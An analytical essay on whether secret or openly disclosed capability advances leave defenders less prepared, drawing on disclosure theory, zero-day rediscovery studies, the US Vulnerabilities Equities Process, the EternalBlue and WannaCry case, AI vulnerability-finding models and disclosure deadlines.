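# Do secret capability advances leave defenders less prepared than open ones?

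## The claim, its terms and a way to test it

A capability advance is a new ability to do harm or to prevent it. For example, a programmer finds a flaw in a web browser, an intelligence agency learns to read a rival's cipher, a laboratory makes a virus spread more easily, or a company trains an AI model that can break into computer networks. In security, disclosure is the decision about whom to tell about a new way to do damage. The discoverer can keep it secret, tell a few people who might build a defence, or publish it.

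The claim under test is that secret capability advances leave defenders surprised, while open ones give them time to prepare. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) compares two sayings that give opposite advice about secrecy. Computer people say "there is no security through obscurity", while military people say "loose lips sink ships". The claim is in line with the first saying.

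### The case for openness

In its strongest form, the claim is that nobody builds a defence against an attack they have never heard of, so a secret advance leaves its targets unprotected for as long as the holder stays quiet. The holder also can't count on being the only one who knows. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2000) pointed out in *Crypto-Gram* that keeping a flaw to yourself does not stop someone else from publishing it, and researchers have tried to measure how often two people find the same flaw. Secrecy also means fewer people are looking for a remedy. *Strictly Confidential*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that government officials who restrict information lose the help of outside scientists and engineers, who are often better at spotting threats.

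One example is US-VISIT, a fingerprint system meant to stop known terrorists at the American border. Two academics, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used performance figures for fingerprint readers from a government website to work out that terrorists could evade the system by degrading their prints. They also found that scanning more fingers of anyone whose prints came out badly would help, even against terrorists who knew exactly how the system worked. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), who describe the case in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, note that the analysis would have been impossible if the government had withheld the figures.

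They also argue that the owner of a chemical plant spends too little on protection because, after an attack, the owner would pay to repair the plant but probably not for the neighbours' long-term medical care. They see public knowledge of the weakness as one way to make the owner spend more.

These arguments are persuasive, but the claim combines three questions: whether defenders get a warning, whether they can act on it, and whether total harm falls. The answers can differ. Schneier mentions a series of credit card thefts in early 2000 that relied on a hole in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch a year and a half earlier, so defenders had both a warning and a remedy before the thefts. Publishing a flaw can also increase both preparedness and harm, because it prepares defenders and, on the same day, arms thousands of people who would never have found the flaw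 themselves.

### Secret, restricted, open

An advance is secret when only its holder knows of it, and open when it is available to anyone. Most of what people do in practice falls between the two and can be called restricted disclosure. A holder can share the advance with chosen defenders, or can tell the public that it exists without supplying the means to use it. Software researchers routinely share privately through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell a product's maker about a flaw, wait for a fix or a deadline, and then publish.

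Announcing a capability without releasing it makes sense only if knowing that something is possible differs from having the means to do it. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms for this distinction. A data hazard is specific information that creates risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk without a detailed specification.

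Announcing a capability can help attackers even if the announcement doesn't explain how to build it. Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Merely demonstrating that such a weapon is possible makes it more likely that someone will set out to copy it. How much an announcement helps attackers presumably depends on what was holding them back. It helps them a lot if they doubted the thing could be done, but much less if they lacked skill, materials or money.

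### Lead time and the exposure window

Dates make these options easier to compare. Let *k* be the day defenders learn enough to act, and *a* the day attackers can use the capability. The lead time is

*L* = *a* − *k*

and it is negative when attackers get there first. Suppose a fix takes *r* days from day *k*, counting the time users need to install it. The exposure window is the period in which attackers can use the capability and defenders have not finished protecting themselves. Its length in days is

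max(0, *r* − *L*).

In an invented example, a software flaw has *r* = 60. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar figure, an industry average of about 63 days for fixing software flaws. In the secret case, one group attacks five times a day from day 0, and nobody notices until day 300. In the open case, the discoverer publishes everything on day 0, and by day 5 anyone can attack, which produces 500 attacks a day. In the restricted case, the discoverer gives the software's maker ninety days' private notice before publishing everything.

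| Case | *a* | *k* | *L* | Exposure | Attacks per day | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret attacker | 0 | 300 | −300 | 360 days | 5 | 1,800 |
| Immediate publication | 5 | 0 | 5 | 55 days | 500 | 27,500 |
| 90 days' notice, then publication | 95 | 0 | 95 | none | 500 | 0 |
| The same, but the fix takes 120 days | 95 | 0 | 95 | 25 days | 500 | 12,500 |

Secrecy leaves defenders much less prepared than immediate publication does. They start 300 days behind and stay exposed more than six times as long, but they suffer about a fifteenth as many attacks. With these numbers, the secret attacker would have to go unnoticed for almost fifteen years to do as much damage as immediate publication.

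This result depends entirely on the invented numbers. If publication drew fewer than about 33 attacks a day, it would do better than secrecy. Counting attacks may also make secrecy look better than it is, because a patient group with a private exploit can pick its targets. If each of its attacks did more than about fifteen times the damage of an opportunist's, secrecy would do worse than publication.

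Private notice works better than both alternatives in this example if users install the fix in time and nobody else finds the flaw during the ninety days. The last row of the table shows the result if users take 120 days to install the fix. A second discovery would do less harm. Another small group that found the flaw on day 20 and attacked five times a day would have 40 days to use it, and would make 200 attacks.

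The formula treats exposure as either present or absent. Schneier's "window of exposure", from the same *Crypto-Gram* essay, is more realistic. It is the area under a curve that plots how many people can exploit a flaw at each moment. The curve rises when someone announces the flaw, and much more steeply when someone publishes an automatic attack tool. It falls as people install the patch, but never quite to zero, because some never do. Advocates of secrecy try to limit how many people can exploit the flaw, while advocates of disclosure try to shorten the time they can do so. Schneier doubted that either approach could succeed, because secrets spread and vendors are slow, and recommended detecting and responding to attacks instead. He had founded a company that sold this service, which gave him a financial interest in the advice but doesn't make it wrong.

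### What decides who gains from publication

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, worked out what affects these quantities in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether a given piece of published knowledge is more useful to attackers or to defenders. The term "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and lists how to steer it towards safety as an open question.

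How much publication helps attackers depends heavily on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Researchers also often excuse publishing by saying that another group is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and think a researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

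How much attackers gain also depends on whether they can use what they read. A paper may contain everything an attack needs, or it may be useless without a large investment in equipment and know-how. Sometimes defensive knowledge helps attackers, as when the design of a detection system helps people evade it. The actors who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a level of ability Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps near-experts, working code helps people with less skill, and a trained AI model helps those who could not have paid for the training.

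The same tests apply to defenders, along with some further ones: how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. An alarm is very useful when it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses in a system, and of almost no use when there is a single obvious misuse that everybody already worries about.

Counterfactual possession and skill mostly determine the date *a*, the alarm mostly determines the date *k*, and the existence and spread of a fix mostly determine the date *r*. If no fix exists, *r* is infinite and no amount of lead time closes the window, so the only thing left to control is how many people can attack.

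Fields differ mostly on this point. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and attackers keep finding flaws on their own, so it makes sense to publish a flaw after a private warning. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no cheap remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Uranium enrichment is the extreme case. Centrifuge designs don't help anyone build bunkers, so Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing the engineering in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own.

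### Why software norms may not suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind the dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear of misuse, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase came from computer security, and critics drew on that field in their replies. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to demonstrate that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them complained that OpenAI was delaying release for several months, while disclosure of software flaws was often delayed by about one month.

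Shevlane and Dafoe argue that borrowing from computer security is a problem because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can't be patched. In one fraud, for example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be hard to make them stop. Automatic detection might help, but it could require surveillance of calls and would flag ordinary conversations by mistake. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose many AI researchers would probably have reached the published insight anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

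The argument still fits impersonation and disinformation. It fits less well for AI models that find and exploit software flaws, because their target is software, which Shevlane and Dafoe themselves count among the easiest things to repair at scale. But the old software norms don't apply unchanged to these models, because disclosing a flaw gives defenders one thing to fix, while releasing a flaw-finding model gives everybody a supply of new flaws that no single patch can fix.

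### What a head start is worth

Two theoretical papers from July 2026 analyze the restricted option for AI models quantitatively and reach different conclusions. Under this option, the developer gives a new model to defenders before anyone else.

Landolt and colleagues treat the contest over each software flaw as a race. The attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit and use it, or work backwards from a patch. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving everyone a better model mainly helps the attacker start sooner. In their simulation, upgrading both sides from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's much newer Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders alone, with attackers one generation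 behind, lowered it to 0.26. Withholding the new model from both sides opened no gap between them.

Landolt and colleagues estimated the best head start for Mythos Preview at about 168 days. That figure deserves little weight, because the estimates of each model's skill came from GPT-5.1 playing a panel of five security experts and the cost of delay was an assumption. The finding that a head start is the best policy is more robust, since it held in 80 to 95 per cent of runs when they varied the skill estimates at random.

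A bigger weakness for this question is that attackers in the simulation get the new skill only when the laboratory releases it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption and allows attackers to steal the model, copy it, or use a rival's. Withholding then delays only those who have no substitute, and if well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, it delays the defenders longer.

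A private head start works, on this view, only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. Suppose defenders deploy at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years. The chance of success is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and an endless one succeeds hardly more often. Under Commey's baseline values, defenders take about five months and attackers a little over a year, and the same head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. So one can infer little from the length of a private period without knowing how fast both sides work.

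This does not show that immediate release is the best policy. Commey separates sophisticated attackers from opportunists, who usually have no substitute for the released capability and so gain almost the full benefit of a public release. In the invented example, opportunists make the 500 attacks a day. Commey compared controlled access, a defender-first period, and two kinds of open-weight release, in which anyone can download, run and modify a model's parameters. Each policy was best under some assumptions, but how often depended heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs.

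### Open about what?

So far "open" has meant sharing the knowledge or the model itself. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer can be open about source code, science, data, safety techniques, goals or capabilities, and to a different degree for each.

Openness about capabilities means telling outsiders what AI can do now and what its developers expect next, which requires no technical detail. Bostrom thought this would help societies prepare and might help a government decide when to intervene. Openness about code and science, by contrast, narrows the gaps between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, nobody has much of a lead, and a developer without a lead cannot pause without falling behind. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to build after the rest of an advanced system is finished. In a tight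 race, a team that spends those six months loses first place to a less careful one.

This second kind of openness can also speed up AI development as a whole, which leaves less time to prepare for it. Bostrom reasons that safety research would probably be fairly open anyway, so it gains less than other AI research from a general push towards openness. Publishing the science may bring both *k* and *a* forward.

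Announcing a capability could give attackers a hint and spur competitors, even if the developer keeps the method secret. The evidence for the effect on competitors is a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which cites a simple model of an AI race that he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In that model, greater transparency about capabilities made the racing worse on average, even when it revealed nothing about design. Rivals who know how close they are have more reason to cut corners. Bostrom was mainly concerned with the arrival of machines far more capable than people, and his analysis contains no data on disclosure, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be for a hacking tool.

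### The missing evidence

Theory gives the conditions under which the claim would hold, and historical evidence should let us estimate the quantities involved. But much of that evidence is missing, and the gaps are not random.

Shapiro and Siegel describe the same problem in the study of terrorism. Researchers can count successful attacks but not the plots that governments broke up, because governments keep those records secret. Outside analysts therefore can't tell whether a year was quiet because the police were effective or because terrorist leaders had other plans.

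The record leaves out secrets that were never disclosed. Some holders kept a dangerous discovery secret until it no longer mattered, and no one was hurt. Leaving out these cases makes secrecy look worse than it was. The record also omits attackers who used a secret discovery for years without their victims noticing, which makes secrecy look better than it was.

The record also omits the attacks that openness prevented. Nobody writes a report when an administrator installs a patch and an attacker moves on, while attacks that follow a publication have dates, victims and often a news story. This biases the record against openness, and there is no reason to expect the various errors to cancel out.

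Historical cases can still test the claim if each one shows when attackers could use the capability, when defenders knew enough to act, how long protection took, and how many people could have attacked in between. If the weaker version of the claim is true, and secrecy leaves defenders less prepared, lead times should be shorter or more negative for secret advances than for open ones. Testing the stronger version, that openness also reduces harm, requires the number of attackers and the damage they did, which are the figures most often missing.

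## Software flaws kept secret: exploit stockpiles and WannaCry

Some of these dates and numbers exist for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or an attack that uses such a flaw. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a computer. Zero-days matter most against careful targets. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) point out that attackers can get into badly maintained systems through old flaws that the systems' owners never patched. To get into a fully updated system, attackers need a flaw its maker doesn't know about.

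### Who buys zero-days

Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, or sell it to somebody who wants to use it. Selling usually pays better. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports that security firms then paid up to $10,000 for exploits they wanted to build protection against, and Google offered up to $60,000 for attacks on its Chrome browser. Confidential clients paid as much as $250,000. A few years later, the broker Zerodium was advertising multi-million-dollar rewards for flaws in software such as Apple's iOS, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017).

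Labour explains little of an exploit's price. Once the researchers in RAND's sample had a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to scarcity, and an exploit stays scarce only while it stays secret. It is useless against anyone who has patched the flaw, so buyers pay more for a flaw that is likely to remain undisclosed. A seller can copy an exploit for free and sell it several times, but each extra user makes it more likely that a victim will notice.

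The buyers include intelligence agencies, police forces and criminals. Many governments can't build exploits themselves and buy finished spyware from companies that can. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of zero-days in 2025, attributed more of them to these commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began keeping track. A vendor may therefore know about a "secret" flaw, and a dozen of its customers may be using it, while the software's maker is unaware of it.

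### How the US government decides

A government that holds a zero-day can use it to spy, or report it to protect its own citizens, who mostly run the same software as everyone else. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Other agencies state their interest in the flaw, and a board drawn from those agencies decides, voting if its members can't agree.

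The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether a patch would reach users, and what intelligence the flaw would provide. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret, and the board must review the flaws it withholds every year. The charter also allows agreements with foreign partners or private sellers to restrict what the government may reveal. Critics mentioned in an article by the security company Pindrop thought the process left agencies room to bypass it.

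Outsiders can't check how well this works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The Director of National Intelligence's office reported 39 disclosures through the VEP in fiscal year 2023 and gave no number for the flaws that agencies kept.

The decision to keep a flaw secret depends largely on how likely someone else is to find it. Secrecy does the public little harm if nobody else ever does, but if a hostile agency already has the flaw, the government is leaving its own citizens open to attack in return for access that its rival also has.

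### How long attacks go unnoticed

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which kept records of programs that users had downloaded on 11 million computers, including files that nobody had yet recognised as malicious. For flaws that had since become public, they listed the malicious files that exploited each one and searched the records for when those files first appeared. If a file appeared before its flaw was announced, they had found a zero-day attack.

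The study found 18 flaws for the years 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. The attacks ran for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days, so defenders started about ten months behind on average. The true average is probably longer, because the method can't detect attacks on flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

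Most of these attacks hit only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. Opponents of publication can fairly cite this rise, but the largest multiples start from very small numbers. If a flaw had been used against three computers, for example, 300 attacks would be a hundredfold rise. The later attacks were also easier to stop, because up-to-date antivirus programs could usually detect them. The researchers could count only files that Symantec had linked to a known flaw, so they may have missed some of the quiet early attacks, which would exaggerate the rise.

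The study supports the weaker version of the claim, that secrecy leaves defenders less prepared. It counts attacks rather than damage, with a stolen industrial design and a blocked virus each counting as one, so it can't show whether disclosure reduced total harm.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Bilge and Dumitras studied flaws that attackers had exploited in secret and that later became public. Ablon and Bogart got access to a private stockpile of just over 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of exploit developers they gave the pseudonym BUSBY. More than half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016.

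Using 127 exploits with good enough dates, they estimated that a flaw remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the stockpile. Over 90 days the figure was below 1 per cent.

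Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that would predict whether a flaw had a long or short life, such as its type, the platform, or whether the source code was public. They found no statistically significant predictors, although the sample may have been too small to reveal any. This is a problem for the VEP, which is supposed to judge how likely each flaw is to be rediscovered.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records instead. They collected 2,679 reports of serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted how many had a second report from an independent finder. The share was 12.7 per cent overall:

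| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable, because the project kept poor records of duplicate discoveries. For example, its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, had been in the code for years when a Google engineer and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's list credits only the engineer.

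These are revised figures. In July 2017, The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the original ones as 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The original abstract also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Critics objected, and later that month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. Many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. The claim about government flaws, which the revised paper dropped, was a thought experiment, since nobody outside the NSA knows what its collection looks like.

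### Why the two rates differ

RAND compared one private group's finds with what the rest of the world made public, while Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws to the same company. Those people often use the same tools and read the same news about where to look, so they are likely to find the same flaws more often. They also report many easy flaws, which more than one person is likely to find. Figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues support this. Its users found the most severe flaws more than once in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next category down.

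The time periods don't match either. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, because after that nobody has a reason to report the flaw again. Their 12.7 per cent is the share of flaws that two people reported before the fix came out, and more than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android duplicates arrived within a month. If the flaws had stayed unfixed for a year, the share would presumably have been higher. So the method has one bias that overstates the rate for hard-to-find flaws and another that understates it, and it's hard to say which is larger.

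Herr and colleagues objected to RAND's figure because it rests on a small, secret dataset (about nine usable flaws per year) that no one else can check. The objection is fair, but RAND's sample looks more like an intelligence agency's stockpile than theirs does. Neither study measured how far two governments' secret stockpiles overlap, which would be the most useful information for VEP decisions.

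### What the rates add up to

A small yearly chance becomes a large one if the holder waits long enough. With a constant rate *p* per year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

The table applies this to RAND's average life of 6.9 years. The last column shows the chance that a holder of ten flaws loses at least one within a year, if the discoveries are independent.

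| Yearly rate | One flaw, 3 years | One flaw, 6.9 years | At least one of ten, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 16% | 33% | 44% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 33% | 61% | 74% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low end of original range) | 39% | 67% | 80% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android only) | 52% | 82% | 92% |

If an agency keeps a flaw secret for 6.9 years, the chance that somebody else finds it is one in three even at the lowest rate, and two in three at 15 per cent a year.

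If flaws became public at a constant rate, RAND's average lifetime of 6.9 years would mean that between 13 and 14 per cent became public each year, more than twice the 5.7 per cent RAND reported. Part of the gap may come from flaws that BUSBY's own researchers disclosed, since disclosure ends a flaw's life without anyone rediscovering it. The 5.7 per cent is also a median of yearly figures that varied a lot. The higher rate is probably the better guide to how long a holder can expect a secret to last, and it is close to the one Herr and colleagues found.

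People draw opposite conclusions from these rates. CyberScoop quoted Herr as saying that a rate this high means agencies should keep fewer flaws secret, or face more scrutiny over those they keep. Ablon and Bogart give two reasons why low overlap could justify keeping flaws secret. Software could contain so many flaws that fixing one hardly helps, because an attacker will find another, or the flaws could be very hard to find. But even a small chance of rediscovery can be too high if the flaw would let an attacker shut down hospitals.

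### What AI does to the rate

Both studies predate AI models that can search code for flaws. These models should raise the rediscovery rate, because they make searching easier and many people use the same few models. They would raise it less if different models, or different runs of one model, tend to find different flaws.

There is some evidence that people using AI tools find the same flaws, and some that different models find different ones. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. His slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), list duplicates among the problems of AI-generated reports, because more than one person runs the same tools. But *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo found little overlap when it ran three different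 models on the same open-source code. Of 121 potential issues, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two and one from all three.

"Almost no common flaws" is a bit misleading for this question. The three models' lists contained 143 finds in total, and 43 of those also appeared on another model's list. A flaw found by one model therefore had about a 30 per cent chance of being found in a single search by the other two. That is far above 5.7 per cent a year, though the issues were only potential flaws and many may have been easy to spot.

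Google has compared an AI system called Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, an older kind of tool that feeds a program generated inputs until something breaks. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reports that over six months Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Fuzzilli found 37. The overlap was 25 per cent. That method underestimates overlap, presumably because engineers fix a bug after the first report, before the other tool can find it. In separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60 per cent. An exploit broker who relied on the older kind of tool would have reason to worry that AI systems would find many of the same flaws.

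None of this directly measures how often an AI model finds a flaw that a government or spyware firm is keeping secret. The closest evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which studied firms with early access to a powerful model. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers were already exploiting fell by about 60 to 70 per cent relative to comparison firms. But the firms were also disclosing more than twice as many flaws, and the number that attackers exploited did not change, so the model seems mostly to have found flaws that attackers didn't have. If AI raised the rediscovery rate to a hypothetical 50 per cent a year, a flaw would have less than a 1 per cent chance of going 6.9 years without being rediscovered, and long-term stockpiling would make little sense.

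Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used an AI model to find a zero-day and were planning to exploit it on a large scale (The Next Web). Google found the flaw first and warned the vendor. Such cases seem rare so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than attack. The 1 per cent figure in the title is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers ignore most flaws, whether or not AI found them.

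### EternalBlue

Rediscovery is only one way to lose a secret. The best-known failure of a government stockpile was a theft.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run code on another machine over a network without a password or the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former officials said that staff had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but that the intelligence gained from it was too valuable to give up.

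In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 it offered a set of Windows exploits for sale. The NSA warned Microsoft, which postponed its February security updates and released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. The worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

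NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The same governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords from infected machines, so a single unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

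### What EternalBlue proves

The dates complicate the argument, often made from this story, that governments shouldn't hoard flaws. The patch came out 31 days before the leak. Counting from the patch, defenders had a positive lead time against everyone except the NSA and whoever already had its tools. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Both worms succeeded because many organisations took more than two months to install the patch, which can happen with any flaw, including one that its finder reports the day they find it.

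Still, the five years of secrecy made things worse. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, most machines would have had the fix long before 2017, because people replace computers and eventually install updates. Microsoft still supported Windows XP in 2012 and would presumably have patched it. Support ended in 2014, and Microsoft released a free XP patch only after WannaCry had started. Early disclosure would probably have led to attacks in 2012, but the attackers would have had to write their own exploit, whereas in 2017 they got a finished one that an intelligence agency had refined for years.

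The flaws may not have been secret in those years anyway. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, an espionage group that researchers link to China, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Microsoft's March 2017 patch fixed one of the flaws the group used. Symantec thought Buckeye might have reconstructed the tools after observing an attack, which would mean the NSA revealed them by using them. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, but they warn against concluding much from such a small sample.

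Estimates of how long a flaw will stay secret should therefore include theft and copying as well as rediscovery. At RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within 6.9 years is 33 per cent. If we also assume, purely for illustration, a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft, the chance that the secret is lost rises to 53 per cent. Even this understates the problem, because a thief tends to take the whole collection, and the holder then has to warn many vendors in a hurry, if it notices the theft at all.

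The NSA's private warning gave Microsoft time to publish a fix before the leak. Without the warning, everyone would have learned of EternalBlue on the day the exploit became free to download, with no patch available. The case is evidence against long secrecy, but it also suggests that a late, restricted disclosure is much better than none.

### Zero-days in 2025 and 2026

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. They attributed at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to groups seeking money.

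One of those money-making campaigns used flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their finances and operations. The attackers were exploiting the software by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and possibly from 10 July. Executives began receiving extortion emails in late September.

The count includes only the zero-days that became known. Charrier and colleagues think it is especially incomplete for routers and security appliances, most of which can't run the software that detects intrusions. Better detection can also raise the count even if attackers do nothing differently. In 2025 researchers recovered more complete chains of exploits against phones than before, and each flaw in a chain counts separately. The count therefore can't show whether governments and spyware firms hold more zero-days than they used to.

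A broader count for 2026 includes flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure. Greig (2026) reports the figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Monthly disclosures of all kinds more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI models compare patches with older versions of the software and work out how to attack people who haven't updated yet. They did not attribute the rise in exploitation to a flood of new zero-days.

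## Software flaws disclosed: deadlines, patches and attacks on unpatched systems

Google's researchers suspect that attackers are learning from patches. If so, defenders' own announcements help attackers. Some of this is unavoidable, because users can't install a fix until its maker releases it. But whoever finds a flaw can choose whom to tell and when, and security researchers have argued about that choice for decades.

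### Silence, full disclosure and deadlines

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell only the software's maker and keep quiet until a fix is ready, however long that takes. Under full disclosure, the finder instead publishes everything at once, so the maker, users and attackers all learn of the flaw on the same day. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the maker gets private notice, but the details become public on a set date even if there is no fix.

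Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed makes sense if nobody else knows about it and the maker is working hard on a fix, because publishing it earlier would expose users to attack for no benefit. But the maker has little reason to hurry. A late fix mostly hurts customers, who don't know they are waiting for one, and the engineers could instead be building something the company can sell.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that for more than a decade its researchers had let software makers set the timing of fixes. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team was also seeing more evidence that attackers found or bought many of the same flaws, which made the delays dangerous.

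A deadline for publication also gives people who find flaws a reason to wait. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American group that passes reports of flaws to software makers, says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that people who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish a flaw themselves to force the maker to act.

### The rules at CERT/CC and Project Zero

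In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The policy is still in force. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

Google's Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2021, if the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero has waited 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install the update.

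| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extra time | Longer if the fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | 14 days if the maker commits to a fix in that time |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days |
| Who gets the details early | The maker and trusted people who can help | Normally only the maker |

The two groups also differ on publishing attack code. Government Technology reported in 2000 that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits. Project Zero publishes code that demonstrates a flaw, and argues that turning it into a real attack nearly always takes a lot more work.

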